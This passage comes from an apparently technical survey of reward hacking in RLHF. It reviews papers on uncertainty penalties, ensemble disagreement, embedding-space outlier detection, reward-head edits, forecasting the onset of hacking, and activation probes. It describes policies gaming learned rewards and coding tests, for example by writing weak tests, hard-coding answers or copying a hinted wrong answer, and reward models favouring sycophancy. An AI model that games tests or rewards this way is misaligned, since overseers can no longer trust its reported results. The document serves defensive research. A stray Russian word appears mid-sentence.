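The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). Halving β doubles the highest gold reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Larger reward models had smaller β. In the earlier example of a linear proxy that missed a small quadratic term, the true reward also has this form, with α = 1.41 and β = 0.28. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to failures on responses outside the training distribution. But the example shows that a pattern the head can't represent can also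 produce a positive β, so we can't tell from the curve what kind of error caused the decline.

Two other results matter for judging uncertainty penalties. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect on gold reward was like stopping the training early, though this may depend on the training settings. An uncertainty penalty therefore has to do better than early stopping to be useful. The второй result is that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data didn't change the gold reward, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially, so the limit was the number of comparisons rather than the training time. In kernel theory, a target with low alignment can produce a learning curve that starts flat like this, but nobody computed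 the alignment for these models, and other findings from the same study contradicted part of the second result.

In the theory, reward error has three sources: directions that the comparisons hardly cover, distinctions that the embedding erases, and consistent annotator bias. A synthetic gold reward rules out annotator bias, an important source of reward hacking, because the gold model provides the labels and its preferences are correct by definition. Errors from the embedding are probably rarer than in practice too, because the gold and proxy models both came from the GPT-3 family and may miss the same distinctions. Most of the remaining error comes from poor coverage, which is the kind of error that posterior variance can detect. Experiments with this design therefore test uncertainty estimates under favorable conditions.

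### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used this design to test an uncertainty estimate that needs only one reward model. For a response with embedding h, it is proportional to

√(hᵀM⁻¹h), with M = λI + Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over both responses in every training pair. This is the coverage factor from the theory of comparisons, except that it uses single embeddings instead of difference vectors.

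The substitution can hide gaps that the estimate should reveal. Suppose that in each of 100 training pairs, both responses are three units longer than average. The comparisons then contain no information about the value of length. But with λ = 1, the entry of M for length is 1,801, so the estimated uncertainty per unit of length is 0.02. With difference vectors, the uncertainty would stay at 1.

The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy on each of two datasets, Anthropic HH (conversations with an AI assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). They randomly reversed 30% of the proxy's training labels. They then optimized a policy using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty, and scored its responses every ten steps.

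| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, formula above | Rises as proxy and gold reward part | Rises as proxy and gold reward part |
| Gaussian process on 2,000 training embeddings | Similar to the last-layer estimate | Rises sharply from step 100 to 500, while the two rewards still agree |
| Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models | Less closely related to the gap | Does not rise steadily with the gap |

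The GP's false alarm on TL;DR may have occurred because the policy moved away from the 2,000 sampled embeddings in directions that made little difference to quality. A GP with a stationary kernel is especially prone to such false alarms because its variance rises with distance in every direction.

The success of the last-layer estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. During PPO without a KL penalty, the policy moves steadily away from its starting point, so almost any measure of this movement will rise along with the gap between the rewards. KL divergence would probably rise too, but the comparison doesn't include it. A more demanding test would check whether the most uncertain responses from a single training step have the most inflated scores.

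### Does the penalty improve the policy?

To use their estimate in training, Zhang and colleagues consider every head whose weights are close enough to the fitted ones, and train the policy against whichever of these heads is least favorable to it. Write g for the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, û for the fitted weights and b for the allowed distance. The worst case then has a closed form:

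lowest reward advantage = g·û − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The method, called AdvPO, penalizes the uncertainty of the average embedding, as a theorem by Zhu and colleagues on pessimistic policies suggests, rather than the average uncertainty of individual responses. If half of the responses deviate by +3 in an uncertain direction and half by −3, a penalty on each response is large, but the AdvPO penalty is zero because the deviations cancel.

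For the final comparison, the researchers trained reward models on the real human preferences in both datasets. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and human annotators decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts; the rest were ties.

| Comparison | HH: wins, losses | TL;DR: wins, losses |
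|---|---|---|
| Last-layer penalty on each response, against PPO | 33.5, 27.0 | 50, 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0, 20.0 | 75, 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5, 25.0 | 55, 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5, 30.5 | 74, 17 |

The penalty seems to help, but much of the gain on TL;DR comes from the reference responses. AdvPO beats both ordinary PPO and AdvPO without references by 57 points. When PPO also uses the references, AdvPO's lead shrinks to 16 points, with a standard error of nearly 10.

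The choice of final checkpoints also favored AdvPO. For PPO, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which is a poor choice if the policy is overoptimizing. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuous increase in uncertainty. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from using uncertainty to decide when to stop training, which would be useful in itself but wouldn't require the new training objective.

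### Predicting the reward model's hidden states

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates uncertainty differently, using the prediction error of a second network. This network, the predictor, is trained on typical responses from the policy to reproduce the hidden state of a frozen reward model at an intermediate layer. Its squared error on a new response measures how unusual the response is, and best-of-N selection subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. Reinforcement learning researchers had previously added similar errors to the reward as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

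A linear predictor shows why the error is larger on unfamiliar inputs. Each gradient step changes the predictor's weights only along the embedding of the training example. If a new input's embedding has a component perpendicular to all the training embeddings, the weights along that component keep their random initial values, so the error from it never shrinks. Averaged over random initial weights, the squared error is proportional to the squared length of that component, which is also the posterior variance of a linear head when the labels have no noise.

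A 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced N answers to each question, with N up to 512, and a reward model trained on the OpenAssistant chat data selected one. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions, which are grade-school math problems. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers many kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

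| Benchmark | Reward alone | Prediction error alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevents most of the decline, and combining it with the reward gives higher accuracy than the reward model alone ever reaches, so it does more than early stopping would. On the other two benchmarks, the best method is to pick the answer with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward. The reward model makes selection worse on those benchmarks, and the penalty helps by replacing it.

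Part of the gain comes from formatting. The prompts specified a format for the final answer, but the reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations that ignored it. In one example, it ranked a wrong, misformatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems, most answers contain the right number and the penalty helps by filtering out badly formatted ones. The 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard also suggests a formatting problem. Many of the questions are multiple choice, so guessing would score far higher, and many of the selected answers probably failed because the grader couldn't find a final answer in them.

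Chat preferences probably contain few comparisons that depend on such a format, so the reward model's error is plausibly of the first kind, in a direction the comparisons hardly cover. But the predictor doesn't measure that coverage directly, because it is trained on data from the policy, not on the reward model's dataset. The predictor would miss a flaw that is common in the policy's responses, even if no annotator had judged a similar response.

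Results also depend on the target and the predictor's size. When the predictor was trained to reproduce a random network, the highest accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's features as the target. Larger predictors matched the hidden states more closely but detected unusual responses slightly less well. Yu and colleagues explain that a larger predictor also becomes accurate on unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

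They also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting with Gaussian embeddings and linear rewards. The proof assumes that the learned reward is exactly right within the subspace that the training data cover, and that the true reward doesn't depend on anything outside it. These assumptions rule out annotator bias and erased distinctions. If the spurious part of the learned reward has the same standard deviation as the true part, ordinary best-of-N obtains 71% of the highest possible true reward, while the penalized version approaches 100% as N grows. The setting can't reproduce the decline in the table, since the true reward under ordinary best-of-N keeps rising with N, as in the Gaussian model of tilting.

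### Reward models that predict their own uncertainty

Developers can also train a reward model to output an uncertainty along with each score. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes PURM, a model with one head for the mean of the reward and another for its standard deviation. Training maximizes the probability of the annotators' choices, averaged over the reward distributions of the two responses in each pair.

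To test how PURM responds to label noise, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. The model's uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed labels became the majority. The posterior variance has the same symmetry, so neither measure helps with consistent annotator bias.

In reinforcement learning, the researchers penalized uncertainty, measured by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached a peak win rate of 54.7% against GPT-4o at step 960. With an ordinary reward model, it peaked at 49.1% at step 640. Ensembles of five reward models peaked at step 896, with win rates between 47.0% and 50.3% depending on how the researchers combined the scores. The ensembles delayed the decline but did not much improve the best policy. A slower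 or shorter run might have had the same effect.

A response with an extremely high score receives almost no penalty, even if the score is a mistake, because its reward distribution overlaps little with the others. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when they differ by 4. Comparing each response with recent ones reduces this problem only once the policy's responses in general have similar scores. The higher win rate suggests that the penalty helped in this experiment, but it could fail against a policy that finds a few responses with very inflated scores.

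### The errors that ensemble members share

Disagreement among reward models is a popular uncertainty estimate, but it can be low where all of them are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows this by splitting each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part specific to that model. Averaging the scores shrinks only the model-specific part, which is also the only part that causes disagreement.

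Suppose that J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared difference between the individual scores and their mean. The two expressions add up to σ². For errors of a given size, more disagreement therefore means a more accurate average. With four models and σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.75 and an error variance of 0.25. With a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.075 and the error variance rises to 0.925. A developer who penalized disagreement would trust the second ensemble more.

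A developer needs judgments from outside the ensemble to detect an error that all its models share. If every model scores one response two points above another, the first response may really be two points better, or every model may overrate it by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish them.

The three kinds of error suggest why reward models share errors. Models trained on the same preferences learn the same annotator biases, and models built on the same language model inherit the same erased distinctions. An ensemble may also fail to disagree in uncovered directions, where it should. If several heads start from zero on the same frozen embeddings and train to convergence on the same comparisons, they reach the same ridge-penalized solution and make identical predictions. This fits a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues, which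 Afrin and Shihab recount, that ensembles help more when their members differ before reward training.

In a test with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole panel. A second test avoided this problem by using exact answers to GSM8K questions. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 questions. Averaging five reward models selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions, compared with about 7.2% for a single reward model on average. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. Penalizing disagreement among the models did not clearly beat plain averaging.

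Measuring the shared error accurately enough to guarantee anything takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derive a statistical bound on how much a selected response can be overrated, but with 80 pairs of graded answers, the bound was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would require around 100,000 pairs.

### Close to the training data and still exploited

Uncertainty penalties are based on the idea that a policy is safer when its responses stay close to the reward model's training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case where the opposite seemed to be true. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimization at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then optimized each version against the average score of three small reward models and measured true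 performance by accuracy on GSM8K.

The measure of hacking is the area between the growth curves of the proxy reward and the true reward, counting only the steps where the proxy has grown more. Closeness to the reward models' training data is measured as the cosine distance between that data's average embedding and the embeddings of a policy's responses before the second phase.

| β | Hacking area | Cosine distance | Disagreement among reward models |
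|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | between the other two | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

The most exploited policy started closest to the training data, but disagreement rose with the hacking area. If the result is right, it is evidence against using distance from the average embedding as a warning signal, but not against using every kind of uncertainty.

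The measurements are too limited to establish even that. With only three settings, a random ordering would produce the same perfect rank correlation one time in six, so the correlation is weak evidence. The settings also differ in more than the starting policy, because β scales the penalty that constrains the policy during the second phase.

The biggest problem is the hacking area. Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by its starting value plus about one ten-millionth, then subtract the true reward from the proxy. In the run with the lowest β, this gap reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, since a later accuracy of 36% would then count as about 3 million. If so, every step with any correct answers produced a huge negative gap and added nothing to the area, and the lowest β may look safest only because of a division by almost zero. The gap was mostly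 negative in the other runs too. They interpret this as the proxy overestimating performance, but by their definition, a negative gap means that the true reward grew faster than the proxy.

The proposed mechanism, that a higher β makes the policy less varied and therefore easier to exploit, also has little support. The three policies had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82. The paper's theorem states that entropy can't rise as β increases, but its proof derives that entropy can't fall.

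There are still good theoretical reasons not to assume that responses close to the training average are safe from reward hacking. Cosine distance to an average ignores how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 10 along topic and 0.1 along length, a response 5 units from the average in topic is ordinary, while one 1 unit away in length is ten standard deviations out, even though it is closer. Rescaling each direction by its spread would correct this, but a policy could still exploit a consistent annotator bias without leaving the region covered by the training comparisons.

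## Detection and forecasting studies: whether hacked responses can be located in embedding space

An uncertainty penalty can improve a policy even if the responses it penalizes aren't the hacked ones. Detection studies are more direct, because researchers label individual responses as hacked or normal and check whether some measurement separates them. The measurement's usefulness depends largely on when a developer can compute it.

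| Signal | Computed from | Earliest time available |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ordinary responses | Reward model's embeddings of finished responses | During policy training, once the policy has moved |
| Known hacking direction | Reward model's embeddings and head | Before policy training |
| Simulated onset of hacking | Counts of hacked responses in earlier runs | Before the run in question |
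| Probe on activations | Internal states of the policy | During policy training, sometimes before the response is complete |

Only the distance requires no examples of the hack.

### Outliers in a compressed embedding

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive detection results in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model, InfoRM, has a narrow layer between the language model and the score. For each response, an encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation τ for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. The model draws a vector s from that normal distribution, and a small neural network (instead of a linear head) turns s into a score.

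Training tries to maximize

I(s; preference) − β I(text; s | preference)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term favors vectors that predict the annotators' choices. The second penalizes anything else the vectors reveal about the text, an idea known as the information bottleneck. Neither term is practical to compute for text, so Miao and colleagues maximize a lower bound. For a chosen response with vector s_c and a rejected one with vector s_r, it is

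log σ(r(s_c) − r(s_r)) − β [KL(s_c) + KL(s_r)]

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry term, and KL(s) measures how far a response's normal distribution is from a standard normal one. Each coordinate contributes ½(μ² + τ² − 1 − ln τ²). A coordinate with μ = 0 and τ = 1 for every response adds no penalty and carries no information. A coordinate with μ = 2 and τ = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats, or 0.23 after multiplying by the recommended β of 0.1. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69 per comparison, so a coordinate has to improve predictions noticeably to offset its penalty.

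The bottleneck discards information that doesn't help predict annotators' choices, which isn't the same as information unrelated to quality. If annotators consistently favor length, length helps predict their choices, and training encourages the encoder to keep it. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

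To find unusual responses, Miao and colleagues first collect responses from the supervised model, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. If m is the average of their vectors and S the covariance, the Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

D(s) = √((s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m))

Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between coordinates, unlike cosine distance to an average. On one dataset, it clearly separated hacked responses from the rest, while Euclidean distance left heavy overlap and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all responses.

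If the supervised model's response vectors are Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. With 128 coordinates, D² averages 128 and exceeds 168 for 1% of the supervised model's responses. Miao and colleagues flag responses above this threshold and call the flagged share the Mahalanobis outlier probability. This share should be about 1% for a policy that still writes like the supervised model.

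The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and fifteen datasets. In every combination, hacked responses lay much further from the supervised model's responses than normal responses from the same policy did. When policies trained against an ordinary reward model, the outlier rate stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The quality of these policies, as judged by GPT-4, fell late in training. In a test with Llama2, stopping training when the outlier rate rose produced a better policy than training to the end or using a KL penalty.

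### What counts as hacked

GPT-4 decided which responses counted as hacked. Its instructions listed three faults: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and drifting away from the question. A confident factual error or a flattering answer would not count. The labels also don't depend on the proxy reward, so a rambling response with a low proxy reward would count as hacked even though it didn't exploit the reward model.

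All three faults are visible in the text, so a developer who can afford GPT-4 could use it as the detector. The distance is cheaper and might generalize to unlisted faults, but that can't be tested with labels that cover only the listed ones. GPT-4 also judged the overall quality of the policies, so any bias in its judgments could affect both results.

Distance from the supervised model's responses also increases when a policy changes in harmless ways. For example, a policy that learned to answer in tables, or to give better answers than the supervised model, would move away from the old responses. In the Gaussian model of optimization, the policy's average embedding moves steadily even when true reward rises throughout.

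The 1% false-alarm rate also needs checking. Before estimating the covariance, Miao and colleagues remove the most extreme supervised responses to make the rest look more Gaussian, which makes the estimated spread too small and the distances too large. They also apply a mapping to the vectors that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. A developer could measure the real false-alarm rate by generating fresh responses from the supervised model and counting how many exceed the threshold.

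Finally, the outlier rate is no longer independent evidence once policies are trained to lower it. Miao and colleagues also train policies with a penalty on the same Mahalanobis distance, and these policies have low outlier rates. The penalty directly enforces low rates, so they don't show that hacking has stopped. GPT-4's preference for the penalized policies is better evidence.

### Why ordinary embeddings are harder

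Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's embeddings were more scattered than in InfoRM's and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that their outlier rate applies only to InfoRM's compressed vectors. The comparison relies on two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, which can distort distances, so measured error rates for both models would be more convincing.

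There is a simple statistical reason to expect the difference, though. In the earlier example where the proxy misses a small quadratic term, optimization shifts responses along one feature. Suppose the embeddings are Gaussian and each test below has a 1% false-alarm rate on reference responses. The first column gives the shift in standard deviations, and the last three give the share of the policy's responses that each test would flag.

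| Shift | Average true reward | Distance, 128 coordinates | Distance, 4,096 coordinates | Test along the shifted feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3.54 | 1.77 (peak) | 6% | 1% | 89% |
| 5 | 1.46 | 21% | 2% | 99.6% |
| 7.07 | 0 | 67% | 4% | nearly 100% |

With 4,096 coordinates, the Mahalanobis distance barely changes even after the policy has lost everything it gained. This distance divides each direction by its own spread, so each irrelevant direction adds as much noise as a relevant one, however small its eigenvalue. Compression helps by removing most of the thousands of irrelevant directions.

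A developer who knows the relevant direction doesn't need compression. In this example, however, the shifted feature is the proxy reward itself, so the test in the last column amounts to flagging high scores. At a shift of 2, it would flag 37% of responses while true reward is still rising, so someone still has to judge whether a detected shift is harmful.

Developers therefore can't readily locate hacked responses in ordinary embeddings, but they could train a compressed reward model as a separate monitor, as Miao and colleagues did when they measured policies trained against ordinary reward models.

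### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. For example, if 1% of responses are hacked, a detector that flags 90% of hacked responses and 5% of normal ones will flag 90 of the 100 hacked responses and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones in a sample of 10,000. Of those 585 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 15%.

If 30% of responses are hacked, 89% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Researchers usually test detectors on policies that already hack a lot, so a larger share of alarms is correct in these tests than would be at the start of training, when a warning is most valuable. For half of the alarms to be correct when only 1% of responses are hacked, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

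A developer who only wants to know whether hacking has started can watch the total share of flagged responses. This share would rise from 5% to 5.85% if 1% of responses were hacked. With 10,000 responses, the increase is almost four standard errors, so it should be detectable. But if a harmless change in style raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the total would rise by slightly more. An increase is therefore a reason to read the flagged responses, but it doesn't measure hacking.

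### Directions from contrasting examples

If researchers have examples of a hack, they can look for a direction in embedding space that separates hacked responses from sound ones. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs for this purpose. For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised sound answers to questions on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing caveat, without changing its length or structure. The other 419 pairs come from an existing general-purpose benchmark.

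Eight open reward models with linear heads scored the sound response higher than the flawed one in 68% to 84% of held-out pairs on average, but some did far worse on particular flaws. When the flaw was the removal of caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored the sound response higher only 21% of the time.

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four types of flaw that it handled worst on the training pairs. For each type, they took the pairs in which the model preferred the hacked response, averaged the embedding differences (hacked minus sound), and scaled the result to length 1. If P is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the edited head is

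u_new = u − αPu

An α of 1 removes the head's sensitivity to these directions, and a larger α reverses it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, one comparison left the head at (0.5, 1), where the second weight is on length. If length is the hacking direction, α = 1 gives (0.5, 0), while α = 1.25 gives (0.5, −0.25), which penalizes length. Liu and colleagues used values from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edited head penalizes the hacking directions it previously rewarded.

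On held-out pairs with the chosen flaws, average accuracy rose from 62% to 86%, a large gain given that each direction came from only about nine misranked pairs. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on the other types of flaw rose for all eight models, but their table shows declines of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them. Scores on a separate benchmark, RM-Bench, mostly improved, but it was not an independent test because they took it into account when choosing α.

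The held-out accuracy is good evidence that the directions matter. Two further arguments in the paper are weaker:

- Directions from the misranked pairs had an average cosine of 0.24 with the reward head, compared with −0.05 for directions from all training pairs. Liu and colleagues infer that misranked pairs isolate what the model rewards. But a pair is misranked exactly when its embedding difference points partly along the head, so the selection guarantees a positive cosine. If the differences were pure noise, spread equally over 100 directions, nine misranked pairs would give a cosine of about 0.23.
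- Removing a general style direction changed accuracy by −0.8 points, removing the remainder of each hacking direction raised it by 5.3, and removing the full direction raised it by 16.7. The paper attributes this to interaction between the components, but a linear head simply adds their contributions. Suppose a hacked response gains 0.6 from style and 0.6 from the remainder, and loses 0.4 for substance. Removing either gain leaves it ahead by 0.2. Removing both puts it behind by 0.4, so the ranking changes only then.

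Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited reward model. That test matters because a head that penalizes missing caveats might reward a policy for adding pointless ones.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the embedding instead of the head. They subtract the average embedding of responses without some property from the average of responses with it, scale the result to a unit vector p, and remove that component from every embedding. With a linear head, this is the same operation as editing the head with α = 1, because

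u·(h − (p·h)p) = (u − (u·p)p)·h

A length direction was found using concise and verbose correct answers to grade-school math problems. An older reward model based on DeBERTa preferred verbose answers. Newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, sometimes preferred a wrong concise answer to a correct verbose one. Removing the direction reduced both errors. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark, the correlation between length and the DeBERTa model's score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across five reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

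The correction also worked in best-of-64 selection. Among responses to the same math question, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Similar edits reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty and, in some models, the preference for answers in a particular position.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then scored the wrong answer above the correct one 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an agreement direction reduced this but also caused problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. No edit to a linear head can separate good agreement from bad if both change the embedding in the same way.

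### Checking a direction before training the policy

Once a developer knows an unwanted direction, the Gaussian model of optimization gives a forecast of how far a policy will move along it. Let v be the direction and C the covariance of the reference policy's embeddings. The optimal policy with a KL penalty of strength β moves the average embedding by Cu/β, so the average of v·h changes by vᵀCu/β. Dividing by the standard deviation of v·h and expressing β through the KL divergence gives

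shift along v, in standard deviations = corr(v·h, u·h) × √(2KL)

The correlation is between the unwanted feature and the reward, among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. A developer can compute it from only unlabeled responses and the trained head. If the DeBERTa model's correlations of 0.61 and 0.07 also held within prompts, then at a KL divergence of 10 nats, the policy's responses would become 2.7 standard deviations longer with the original reward model and 0.3 longer with the corrected one. Real embeddings aren't Gaussian, so the exact figures could be wrong, but the calculation can still rank the unwanted features that a policy is likely to amplify.

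Locating hacked responses in embedding space doesn't work for a hack that nobody has thought of. The developer knows which way the average embedding will move, but that movement combines every feature correlated with reward, including the good ones. Searching the embeddings for suspicious directions doesn't solve this, because with 20 contrasting pairs and 4,096 coordinates, some direction will almost always separate the pairs perfectly, even if the labels are random. Such a direction is informative only if it also separates new labeled pairs, and someone has to recognize the hack to label them.

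### Forecasting when hacking takes over

A known direction in embedding space suggests how a policy's responses will change during training, but not when. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast the onset of hacking in coding tasks. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. Their reward comes from a program that runs tests, so there is no learned reward model and no embedding. They created two loopholes, one that let the policy pass by writing its own weak tests and another by hard-coding the answers to visible examples.

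Deng and colleagues found that onset does not depend mainly on how often the initial policy hacks. Some policies with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach onset than policies with a lower rate. Onset also varied widely between runs from the same initial policy when the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem changed. More responses per problem made onset earlier, probably because the policy was more likely to find the loophole. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being a hack, the chance of at least one hack is 1.6% with 16 responses and 6.2% with 64.

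For every problem, the simulator stores the policy's probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or any other failure, rather than its weights. At each step it draws simulated responses from these probabilities and updates the probabilities for all the problems, so success with a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the update rule to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then predicted runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with eight training recipes not used in the fitting.

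The simulator predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3%, and its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

That comparison exaggerates the simulator's advantage. Splitting ten runs in half tends to pair a late median in one half with an early median in the other, which makes the halves look like poor predictors of each other. For averages, the halves differ by exactly twice the distance of either from the overall average. The reported errors have almost this two-to-one ratio, which suggests that the simulator came close to the overall ten-run medians. That would still be an impressive forecast from runs of a much smaller model.

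Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose among several orderings they had designed for the same problems. They picked four that did well in simulation. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these four than with four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

The method requires a known loophole, a program that recognizes the hack, and earlier runs in which it occurred. With a learned reward model, the policy may drift gradually toward exaggerated versions of good responses, and no program can count the hacks. But the finding about initial policies probably holds there in a similar form, because the reward model and the initial policy's embeddings can't determine when hacking will start if the developer hasn't yet chosen the learning rate, the prompts and the number of samples.

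### Signals from the policy's activations

A policy's activations are the internal states of the network that writes the response, while a reward model's embedding comes from a separate network that reads the finished response. If two policies write the same text for different reasons, the text has the same reward-model embedding, but the policies' activations can differ. Activations might therefore reveal a hack earlier, though the kernel theory of reward models doesn't describe activations.

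Policies that train in coding environments with exploitable tests appear to learn about the tests before they hack persistently. They get better at predicting which programs the tests will accept and at reasoning about how passing the tests differs from being correct. A score from direct probes of this ability forecasts the onset and severity of hacking while the hacking rate is still low. Removing the corresponding directions from the activations reduces hacking, which suggests they play a causal role. Unlike a simulation from earlier runs, this forecast can only be made once the policy has started training.

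Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, look for signs of hacking within a single coding session. They used 103 sessions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, many of them on tasks with deliberately wrong tests that only a hack can pass. Their probe is a direction that separates passages in which the model decides to hack from passages in which it declines to. Projections onto this direction fluctuated strongly before a hack, so the researchers hypothesize that the highest value in a stretch of text may be a better warning than the average. Such a warning could stop an individual action, but it comes too late to help choose a reward model.

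Probes add little when the hack is already visible in the output. One small experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with a faulty checker that also accepted a particular wrong answer, which the prompt displayed as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. A linear probe on the activations then separated hacked from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but comparing the answer with the hint identified every hack without access to the activations. On the last word of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was only 0.565.

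Making the checker also require several lines of working, so that the hack would be harder to spot, did not help the probe. The policy never produced fake working that ended in the hinted number, so training had no hack to reinforce, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This was a single run of a very small model, and a more capable policy might learn the disguised hack. Probes are more useful on open-ended tasks, where no program can recompute the right answer.
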